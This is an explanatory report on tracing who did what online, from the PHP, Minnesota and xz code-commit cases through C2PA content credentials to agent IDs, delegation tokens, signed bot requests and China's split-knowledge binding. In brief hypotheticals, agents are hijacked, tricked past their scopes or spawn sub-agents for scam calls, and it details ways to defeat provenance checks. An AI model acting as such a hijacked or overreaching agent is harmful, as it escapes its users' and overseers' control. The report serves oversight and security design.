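On 28 March 2021 two malicious commits appeared in the code of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. One was under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's creator, and the other under the name of Nikita Popov, a leading developer. Popov (2021) announced the next day that everything pointed to a break-in on the project's own git server, and that PHP would move its code to GitHub.

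He corrected this nine days after the commits, in PHP's incident update. After the first commit, he had reversed the change and withdrawn Lerdorf's access. In hindsight, he thought withdrawing access made little sense, because anyone with permission to push could have used Lerdorf's name. After the second commit, he checked the logs of the program that controlled access to the repository. The logs had entries for all the neighbouring commits but none for these two, so he concluded that the attacker must have taken over the server.

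Popov didn't know at the time that the server also accepted pushes by password, through a route that bypassed that program. The web server's log for this route showed logins under Lerdorf's username and then under Popov's. The attacker had tried a few wrong usernames for Popov and got in soon after finding the right one. Popov suspected that PHP's database of users had leaked, although he couldn't explain why someone with the database would need to guess usernames.

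So the names on the commits did match the accounts that pushed them, but the commits couldn't have shown this. Popov needed a log he hadn't known was relevant, and even with it he could trace the commits only to two stolen accounts. If PHP had required signed commits, as its developers discussed afterward, the attacker would have needed secret keys as well as passwords. That would probably have stopped this attack, but it wouldn't have revealed who was behind it.

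### Minnesota: real names and a wrong guess about intent

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the Linux kernel's reviewers would notice deliberately planted bugs. They emailed patches "under false identities", according to a report by Linux's Technical Advisory Board quoted in Cook (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. According to LWN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two sock-puppet accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was meant to contain a bug but turned out to be valid. The other three contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

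In April 2021 a student at the university sent more faulty patches, this time under his own name. He said they came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, knew about the earlier experiment and thought these patches were part of it. Edge reported that he prepared to reverse 190 older commits from the university's email addresses, set aside 68 more to check by hand, and told other maintainers to reject the university's future work by default.

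He had identified the right person but misjudged the motive. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed that the student's April patches were poor but sent in good faith. The deliberate bugs had come from other addresses the year before. Another developer, Doug Ledford, had already objected that the 190 commits were "collateral damage" and that the list missed the addresses behind the malicious patches. Ts'o (2021) replied to him on the kernel's mailing list that the reversals were going through normal review and that reviewers were asking to keep quite a few of the commits.

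The kernel developers eventually re-examined 435 commits, as Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reported. A reader's comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 reviewers in the board's acknowledgements. Some caution was reasonable after the deception, since a planted bug can be identical to a careless one. Kroah-Hartman could not have told them apart by a signature or verified name. He inferred the motive from the student's university, which turned out to be poor evidence.

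### xz: a good record and no known person

The xz project makes a small compression program that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it alone for years when a contributor called Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. In 2022, several otherwise unknown accounts complained about Collin's slow progress and urged him to bring in help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to commit code and publish releases. Holtgrave and colleagues cite the case as an example of developers granting access based on trust.

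In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a hidden backdoor that would have let its maker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March after he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then, the releases had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that people stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects "only by luck and manual review".

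The Jia Tan identity had made hundreds of commits over more than two years, and the backdoored releases carried valid signatures from its own key, so the attacker didn't need to forge a name or steal an account. This was the kind of established pseudonym that the LWN reader had defended. It had a real reputation, which whoever was behind it was apparently willing to sacrifice. No one has publicly linked the name to a person, and it may have belonged to a group. Some investigators looked for clues in the commits' time zones, which mostly matched China's and occasionally Eastern Europe's, but these come from the committer's own computer and are as easy to fake as a name.

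Git's record of the content was incomplete too. The repository contained the malicious code, which the attacker had hidden in files that looked like test data. But the script that unpacked those files was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code from which the makers of Linux systems usually built the program. Anyone who compared an archive with the repository could have seen the extra script, but archives often contained automatically generated files that weren't in git, so a difference wasn't unusual.

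## Content credentials: a signed history for files, 2019 to 2026

Wikis and git keep a history where people do the editing. A photograph usually leaves that place when people download it, crop it and post it elsewhere without the photographer's records. Content credentials therefore put a signed history inside the file.

Adobe began work on signed file histories in 2019 with its Content Authenticity Initiative, and the BBC and Microsoft developed a similar scheme called Project Origin. Both contributed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publishes the standard and has over 300 members. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the standard in October 2023. Some phones, editing programs and AI image generators now also support it.

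### One photograph from camera to news site

The history consists of one or more *manifests*, each of which describes the file at one stage. Suppose a press photographer called Nadia takes a picture of a flooded bridge. Under version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, her camera makes the first manifest like this:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One records that the camera created the picture. Others may give the camera model, the time and the location.
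2. It hashes the image and stores the hash as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches the certificate for that key.
5. If it is online, it gets a timestamp for the signature from an outside service.

The camera then embeds the manifest in the image file. If someone paints a car out of the picture, the image no longer matches its hash. If they also replace the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

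The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and would have to contain a hash of itself. The standard therefore lets a camera exclude part of the file from the hash, and some cameras exclude more than the manifest. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS location. They changed the location in one of its photos, and a C2PA-certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

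Nadia then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program, which checks the camera's manifest, keeps it in the file and adds a second one. The new manifest records the crop, the brightening and the result of the check, and contains a hash of the edited image. It also lists the original photo as an *ingredient*, the standard's term for source material. If Nadia pasted in a sky from another picture, that picture would be an ingredient too. An AI image generator can also record the user's prompt as an ingredient. When the newspaper's publishing system shrinks the picture for the web, it adds a third manifest.

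A reader can compare only the newest manifest with the picture on the site, because the hashes in the two older manifests belong to versions the reader doesn't have. The reader can still check the older signatures, but has to rely on the editing program and the publishing system to have confirmed that the earlier pictures matched their hashes.

The newspaper can also delete an old assertion, such as a location that would endanger somebody, but the new manifest has to declare the deletion.

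A checking tool reports one of three results for a sound manifest. "Well-formed" means that the manifest follows the format. "Valid" means that the signature is also good. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also comes from an issuer on a list the tool accepts, which matters because anyone can create their own certificate. C2PA keeps the main list, called the Trust List, and sets requirements for the issuers on it. C2PA (2025) cautions that even trusted content credentials don't establish whether the recorded history is true.

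A manifest without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A timestamp prevents this by showing that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid. Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of an image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

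They also found that an attacker can replace the timestamp without verification tools detecting the change, because the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp. An honest timestamping service certifies only the current time, so the replacement should only make a picture look newer than it is. That could still help someone present a photo of last year's flood as one taken this week.

### Who signs and who is named

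None of the three signatures on the bridge photo is Nadia's. Since version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, the signer has normally been a device, a program or an online service. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the standard therefore separates "created" assertions, which come from the signer, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. If Nadia types her name into the camera's settings, the name is a gathered assertion. The signature protects it from later changes, but the camera's maker takes no responsibility for whether it is her real name. The author field of a signed Git commit works in much the same way.

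Nadia needs an *identity assertion* to attach her name to the picture in a way that others can check. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), defines these assertions. The holder of an identity credential signs a list of the assertions that the named person vouches for, and this second signature goes into the manifest alongside the device's. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes it as a trust signal independent of the device's. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the device can describe the location, the edits and the use of AI, while the named person can describe who made the content and who appears in it.

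SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* describes how the programmer Tim Bray examined his own identity credential. He concluded that it amounted to Adobe reporting LinkedIn's claim that Clear, an identity-checking company, had seen a government ID in his name. Anyone who relies on the credential has to trust all three companies.

Naming people became a separate, optional step partly for technical reasons. The first versions of the standard included an author assertion, but it didn't securely tie the author's identity to the content, according to slides from Trust Over IP (2024). C2PA withdrew it and concentrated on what machines can record, such as when a photo was taken, rather than who took it, which a camera can't determine.

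There is also a strong case for leaving the name out. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents human rights abuses. She wants to show that she works for a known news agency without revealing her name to a hostile government. The agency would also rather not be able to identify her from a picture, because a court or ministry could then force it to do so. A signature in the agency's name is enough here, since it lets readers hold the agency to account for the picture while keeping the photographer safe.

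The option to leave out a name protects only people who know about it. A 2026 report by the human rights group WITNESS describes a fictional filmmaker whose editing program attaches her account name to every file by default. She sends a press freedom organisation a clip that she believes is anonymous, but it includes her name. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes this scenario and another, in which an organisation leaves its name off footage from a war zone but signs its other work openly. Both were made with the same uncommon program, so a government can match the program's signature and work out who was filming. WITNESS invented these cases to illustrate risks, and they aren't evidence that either has happened. But the second requires only public files, and uses the same method as investigations that compare the browser versions of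 Wikipedia accounts.

Other publishers want people to recognise them. In October 2026, the British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it was trying out the technology to help people spot its genuine content.

### Platforms that lose the manifest

Most people see pictures and videos on social media, where the manifest is often lost. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with content credentials to eight large platforms, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, in a notice inside the description, where few would look, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

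The publication Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. They correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest rate. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

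These audits counted labels, and a platform may fail to label a file for reasons other than a lost manifest. Meta's AI tool, for instance, didn't appear to add content credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The tool instead used a plain metadata field from the IPTC, which sets standards for news photos. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did label everything from OpenAI's tools, so much of the problem seems to be that companies haven't agreed on which marks to write and read.

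A file can also lose its manifest before anyone uploads it. A writer for The Decoder saved a video from OpenAI's Sora site with its download button and found the credentials intact. Saving the same video through the browser's right-click menu produced a copy without credentials.

A missing manifest therefore proves nothing about where a file came from. Once Nadia's photo has passed through one of these platforms, a checking tool can't distinguish it from a picture taken with an older camera or an AI fake whose maker removed the credentials. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard offers no protection against complete removal of the credentials. Even so, the World Privacy Forum points out that the absence of credentials can lower trust in a file, which would penalise people who left them out for their own safety.

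### The Nikon Z6III

A valid manifest can also be wrong. In late August 2025 Nikon introduced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera, aimed mainly at news organisations. Within days Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, found a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera would sign the combined picture even if most of it came from an unsigned photo, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) explains. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September.

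Horshack then got the camera's signature on an AI-made image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign images. Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

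Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. When they later tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera, one certified tool, Adobe's, reported the signature as valid, and another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Adobe's tool could do this and still be certified because the standard makes checking for revocation optional. C2PA made it optional to protect privacy, because a tool that queries the issuer about a certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a tool could download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids such lists. Their argument seems stronger than C2PA's.

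Strict checking wouldn't have separated the genuine Nikon photos from the fakes either. The secret key had stayed in the right camera, which signed something it shouldn't have. Under the standard's rules, the revocation would invalidate a genuine photo without a timestamp, but a fake timestamped before the revocation would remain valid.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and certification

C2PA lets publishers recover a lost manifest from a copy stored elsewhere. The newspaper can store a copy of the manifest for Nadia's photo in an online repository and hide an identifying number in the pixels as a *watermark*. If a platform removes the manifest, a tool reads the number from the picture and fetches the copy. Without a watermark, the tool can compute a *fingerprint*, a short description of what the picture looks like, and search the repository for a close match. Unlike the hash in the manifest,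 the watermark and fingerprint can still work after someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

This tolerance also makes them less secure. A fingerprint search can return the manifest of a similar picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds that an attacker can craft an image to match the fingerprint of someone else's image and pick up its history. The paper also describes files in which a valid manifest records human work while a watermark marks the image as AI-made. The manifest and the watermark each pass their own test, so a tool that reads only one misses the conflict.

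*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, recommends watermarks for information that isn't critical to security, such as a pointer to the manifest. It notes that keeping the watermarking method secret makes it harder to attack but prevents the public from checking the marks independently. A mark that an AI company puts on everything its model makes also can't identify the operator who asked for the picture.

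C2PA set up a certification programme in 2025 to deal with faulty products. Makers of cameras, software and checking tools sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they follow the standard. The certificate for a signing product records how well the maker protects its key, so readers can give less weight to signatures made with a poorly protected key.

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, think the programme is too weak. They say it relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's functions or source code. Two certified tools gave contradictory results on the Nikon image, which supports their view. Some of their suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the standard and in the Pixel 10 Pro, but they found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They call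 content credentials a promising idea but advise against relying on them yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### Laws on marking AI-made content

Several governments now require marks on AI-made content, whether or not the maker uses C2PA's standard.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on AI-made content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the service's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

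The transparency rules of the EU's AI Act came into force at the beginning of August 2026, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. They require companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Techdirt reports that the rules led Anthropic to start watermarking text.

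California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and must let users add a visible one. They must also offer a free checking tool, which must not reveal personal details about whoever made the content. From 2027, large platforms must show users the origin data they find in a file and must not knowingly remove it. These two requirements address the failures in the Washington Post and Indicator tests.

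The Chinese record of who received an unlabelled copy comes closest to identifying an operator, and the service keeps that record. The marks themselves identify a model or its provider. WITNESS worries that a government could require a verified name in every manifest without changing the C2PA standard.

### From files to actions

When an AI agent writes a report or edits a photo, its software can sign a manifest for the resulting file. C2PA's definition of an actor includes software, and version 2.3 added plain text to the supported formats. An agent that buys a train ticket or deletes a customer's record may produce no file that a manifest could describe. The haulier would have seen only the new date even in a signed copy of Maria's project plan.

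Some companies and standards groups are working on this gap. Digimarc, a watermarking company, sells a C2PA-based product that records what agents consume and produce, so that a business can check a document before an agent acts on it (Help Net Security, *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, hosts a community group with a wider aim. The group aims to create tamper-evident records of the actions themselves, including the forms an agent submits, the code it runs and the purchases it decides on. W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group* states that there is "currently no agreed upon way to prove what the agent actually did". Community groups can draft specifications, but those drafts are not W3C standards.

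## Identifiers and delegated authority for agents, 2024 to 2026

An agent that buys a train ticket may leave no file to sign, but its software could attach an identifier to each request it sends to the ticket seller. In 2024 researchers began to work out what such an identifier should contain, who should issue it and who should be able to read it. Others have since designed ways for an agent to prove that someone gave it permission to act.

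### An ID for each session

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) examines how governments and the public could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might show only that an agent was involved in an interaction, or it might identify a specific agent and link to a card listing its tools, goal, test results and operator. A bank could then refuse an agent that hadn't passed a security test. A regulator with reports of a scam could look up the card and ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down.

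The same paper raises the main privacy objection. If people hand many of their daily tasks to agents, a record of what the agents do is nearly a record of what the people do. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few providers. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting detailed information only where the risk justifies it, and don't call for introducing identifiers immediately.

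In June 2024, a second paper set out the ID itself. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare it to the tail number on an aircraft, which identifies one particular plane and leads to its maintenance history. They would give an ID to each session, because two sessions of the same model can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The ID could be as simple as `assistant-4:7c21e9`, with the name of the system before the colon and the session's own code after it. It would contain or link to further information, and they tentatively suggest starting with:

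- the provider's published description of the system
- a database of incidents involving that system
- the IDs of any sessions that started this one, or that it started

The provider would issue the ID, since it can create one whenever a user opens a new chat, and would send it with each request the agent makes to an outside service. The service, the user and any other agent involved would see the ID, and auditors and regulators might receive it later. The provider could leave the user's name out of the ordinary version and disclose it only to the authorities.

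An ID is useful only if others can't fake it. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the service, but encrypted connections already prevent this. Someone could also invent an ID in a well-known provider's name, which services would be able to detect if the provider digitally signed its IDs. Finally, someone could copy a genuine ID onto a different agent's requests. To prevent this, the signature has to cover both the ID and what the agent sent, much as a C2PA manifest contains a hash of its picture.

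Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts a dozen other agents, some through other providers, to make them. The phone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the providers and follow the links back to the first session and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway through IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The fraudster could also choose a provider that doesn't issue IDs, or run an open model on his own computer.

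The phone company could refuse calls from agents without an ID, but that would also shut out honest people who run their own agents, including small developers who can't or don't want to go through a large provider. The January paper warned that such rules could push people towards approved providers, even ones that keep intrusive logs or whose agents work badly in the user's language. Both papers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that automatically gives websites free certificates, as a model for issuing IDs to people who run their own agents. Free IDs would reduce the burden on small developers, but a fraudster could get one just as easily. The June paper recommends that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do.

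Even a widely adopted ID scheme would leave gaps in attribution. A user can lend an ID, or break the link between two sessions by copying the text of one into the other. If a thief sends spam using a stolen ID, the complaints will lead to the wrong person, who may not know enough about the system to point out the error. Chan and colleagues therefore think investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive.

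### Binding an agent to a legal identity

An ID of this kind identifies a session, but a victim who wants compensation needs a person or company to claim against. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025) calls the missing step *identity binding*, which means checking the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only for a good reason, such as legal action.

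The intermediary's database would be a target for theft, and people who feared exposure might stop using agents for sensitive purposes such as whistleblowing. Chan and colleagues accept that binding won't suit every use of agents. Binding matters more for an agent that signs contracts than for one that looks up opening hours.

A third party could also certify something about an agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information afterwards. On the web, a company called TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but often didn't check their policies. A study published in 2009 found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Sites with something to hide had more reason to buy a seal. Seals on agents' IDs could have the same problem unless somebody supervises the certifiers.

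### A token for Maria's agent

Neither an ID nor a binding shows what the agent had permission to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed record of that permission. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets someone allow a calendar program, for example, to read their airline bookings without giving it their airline password. It also uses OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth through which a company such as Google confirms a user's identity to other websites.

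The proposal involves three *tokens*, which are small pieces of data that a service can check. One identifies the user and is the same as in an everyday login. Another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The new one is the *delegation token*, which the user signs to give the agent limited authority. If Maria had used one to let an agent look after her firm's project plan, it might have looked like this:

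```
delegated by   Maria        (hash of her ID token: 51ac)
delegated to   plan-agent   (hash of its ID token: e07b)
may            read the supplier's emails
               change dates on the project plan
may not        delete pages or invite users
expires        Friday 18:00
signed         with Maria's key
```

At 14:02 on Thursday the agent asks to move the delivery date and presents the tokens. The server that hosts the plan then makes four checks:

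1. It confirms with the sign-in company that the tokens for Maria and the agent are genuine.
2. It checks that both match the hashes in the delegation token, and that Maria's signature is valid.
3. It checks that the token hasn't expired and that Maria hasn't revoked it.
4. It checks that changing a date is among the permitted actions.

All four succeed, so the server makes the change and can record it as "plan-agent, for Maria". The server would refuse if the agent tried to delete the page, or tried to do anything after six o'clock on Friday.

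By contrast, an agent that logs in with Maria's password, as many coding agents do with a developer's login, can do whatever Maria can for as long as the password works. The page's history records only "Maria". She can tell the agent not to delete anything, but the server doesn't receive that instruction and won't enforce it. To stop the agent, she has to change her password, whereas revoking a token would leave her own access unchanged.

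A service that can't identify a user as an agent can also make mistakes itself. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with an ordinary account. The portal gives it all the records, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis with a standard note that it didn't use all the available information, and the doctor overlooks the note. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

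But the token wouldn't show who chose 10 June. Maria gave the agent permission to change dates, so every check would succeed whether she chose the new date or the agent misread an email. The haulier would at least know which agent made the change and that Maria had authorised it to edit the plan.

Writing a good scope is also hard. "Keep the plan in line with the supplier's emails" is a natural instruction, but ordinary software can't tell whether a particular edit obeys it. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate such instructions into precise rules about which files and data the agent may read or change, which the user then approves. The server can enforce those rules even if somebody tricks the agent. But Maria might approve a mistranslation without noticing, and an attacker might try to influence the translating model. And while rules about files can keep the agent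 from opening the accounts, they can't prevent it from putting a wrong date in a document it is supposed to edit.

The sign-in company is another weak point, because it takes part whenever one of Maria's agents gains access to a service and could build a detailed picture of her activities. It could give each service a different pseudonym for her, which would make it harder for the services to link their records, but the company would still know all the pseudonyms. An alternative is a *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that the agent carries and that a service can check without involving the sign-in company. This is better for privacy, but South and colleagues note that there are fewer established tools for renewing and revoking these credentials.

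### Signed web requests

Most websites that agents visit have no arrangement with the agent's operator, and many website owners just want to know what software is contacting their site. The usual clue is the *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself with each request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that this is weak evidence because anyone can send any string. A program that copies websites against their owners' wishes can call itself a well-known search engine. An honest agent may also send a browser's string, because it uses that browser and needs pages to display properly.

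Lists of IP addresses are harder to fake but can be confusing, because many agents run on rented machines. The cloud company that owns the addresses may publish them as its own while the agent's company also publishes them. An agent could instead share a secret with each site it visits, but that would require an arrangement with every site.

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft's scheme is generally known as *Web Bot Auth*. The company behind an agent publishes its public keys at a web address that it controls. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and includes that address. The website fetches the keys from the address and checks the signature. An impostor can enter another company's address but can't produce a signature that matches the keys there. If the signature is valid, the site can use the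 address to recognise, limit or block the agent. The company can replace its keys without establishing a new identity.

As Meunier and Major state, a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who captures a signed request may be able to resend it before the signature expires. The draft leaves delegation and identifying human users to other standards, so a signature wouldn't connect the agent to Maria.

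Signing is also optional, and a company that gets a bad reputation can abandon its web address and set up another. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. It protects them from impostors, but it can't detect an agent that poses as a person. A site could encourage signing by slowing down or rejecting unsigned requests. This would burden small developers less than a rule that agents must come from approved providers, because anyone with a web address can publish a key. Small developers would still be at a disadvantage if sites admitted only companies they had heard of.

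Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though more may have started since.

Some communities have banned agents instead of asking for labels. W3C's minutes of a Credentials Community Group meeting (2026) record that the group had begun enforcing a ban on AI agents on its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable person. Such a ban still relies on someone recognising agents that post anyway.

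### Work on standards up to December 2026

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the Web Bot Auth draft. The version of 1 September 2026 is still work in progress. Anyone can also submit an individual draft to the IETF. These drafts are proposals, and they lapse after six months unless somebody renews them.

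*Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would add a card to Web Bot Auth in which an agent's company describes the agent's purpose and how often it is likely to send requests. The company writes the card itself, so a signature on it would prove where the card came from but not that it was accurate.

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), also an individual draft, deals with agents that delegate work to agents at other organisations. Suppose Maria lets her agent arrange a delivery between 3 and 14 June. Her agent asks the supplier's agent for a slot, and the supplier's agent contacts the haulier's booking system. Under the proposal, each of them could narrow the permission but not widen it. The supplier's agent could ask for a slot between 10 and 12 June, but not one in July. The haulier's system could check the whole chain itself, even if the haulier had never dealt with Maria's firm. With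 existing tokens, according to the draft, the issuer's own policy is often the only thing that prevents a later agent from claiming more authority than an earlier one had.

A chain of permissions still doesn't record what the agents did with them. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to hold a session on this problem. The related draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes records from which an auditor could reconstruct everything from the user's intent to the final action, including each delegation and each decision to allow access. Kühlewind's request was unsuccessful in July, but an AUDIT session did take place at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

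Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. If the supplier's agent logs in to the haulier's system with an employee's password, the haulier receives no token to check, and its log records only the employee. The records at Maria's end don't help the haulier unless somebody connects them to that login by other means.

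The OAuth working group also held a joint session in San Francisco with WIMSE, a group that works on how running programs prove their identity to one another. They discussed an ambiguity in the "client identifier" that OAuth gives each program requesting access. Flanagan reports that people haven't always been clear whether it identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. The difference may not matter much for a calendar program, but with agents, only an identifier for the running copy could single out Maria's session or show whether a request came from her agent or a sub-agent.

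NIST is asking similar questions about agents inside organisations. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Comments closed on 2 April. NIST's project page now summarises the responses and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. According to Galluzzo, the responses have shaped plans for a project to demonstrate how identification could work in practice.

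### What an agent reveals about its user

Flanagan worries that these standards could make it much easier to track people. A person's browsing may show that they visited several airlines' websites. But their instructions to an agent might also show that they need a seat suited to a medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount, and have to reach a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need most of this information. If an agent passes on its user's intentions to prove its authority, and uses the same identifier everywhere, several services could combine what they know about the user.

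She points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A hotel needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend £200, and perhaps that somebody will take responsibility for the booking, but it doesn't need the guest's whole travel history. It is difficult to provide this privacy while still giving a defrauded hotel someone to pursue.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a system in China that tries to do both. Its four authors come from organisations that built or take part in the system, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. They call the method *split-knowledge binding*. Suppose a woman called Li wants to use a shopping agent:

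1. Li proves who she is through an app run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry sends a reference number, say R58, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. It doesn't send her name.
2. The Center links R58 to her agent's public key and gives the agent a credential, which states that a verified person is behind it.
3. When the agent buys something, it presents a fresh proof based on that credential. The shop keeps the proof but doesn't learn who Li is.
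4. If the agent defrauds the shop, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over R58, and then order the ministry to provide the name that belongs to it.

The ministry knows Li's name and the Center knows which agent is in use, but neither knows both. A hacker or dishonest employee would have to get into both databases to identify her, and shops have no names to leak or sell. The scheme meets the paper's definition of accountability because a specific person can still be held legally responsible. It also needs the proofs that shops keep, since knowing who owns an agent doesn't help without evidence of what the agent did.

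Protecting Li's privacy prevents the shop from investigating for itself. If the authorities don't take up the case, the shop can't use this system to find out whom to sue. Under such rules, Daniel Brandt could not have identified the person who wrote the Seigenthaler hoax.

A more fundamental objection is that the ministry and the Center belong to the same state. The paper acknowledges that the state can compel both to disclose what they know, and that only law and procedure, not a technical barrier, prevent misuse. The agencies don't notify the person being traced. Each may keep a log of its own part in a trace, but nobody can currently combine the logs to look for patterns of abuse, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the secret. The government can also have the Center disable all of Li's agents through R58, without anyone needing to know her name.

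The authors concede that a cryptographic scheme would resist abuse better, since several independent parties would each hold part of a key and nobody could identify Li unless enough of them cooperated. They chose the two agencies because China's national identity service already worked with anonymous references. They add that the state would probably appoint the key-holders too. They consider a system like theirs acceptable only where courts credibly restrain the authorities that do the tracing, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. Their design therefore does little to reassure people who fear the government, though it addresses fears about companies well.

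Even a lawful trace may end with the wrong person. After passing the face check once, Li can link any number of agents. A fraudster could pay her to link his, and the trace would correctly lead to Li rather than to him. If her agent starts sub-agents that share its connection to the system, they also share its key, so the record can't show which of them acted.

Shops might also work out her identity without having the identifier traced. The agent's public identifier is the same everywhere, so shops could pool their records of it. If the agent books one family's dental appointments, those records will soon reveal who the family is.

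The paper describes linking an agent as voluntary under current law. Services can demand the credential, which puts the same pressure on small developers as any other ID requirement. If a service doesn't demand it, an operator can run an agent without one, and the two agencies will have nothing to disclose.

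## Coding agents act under people's accounts, 2025 to 2026

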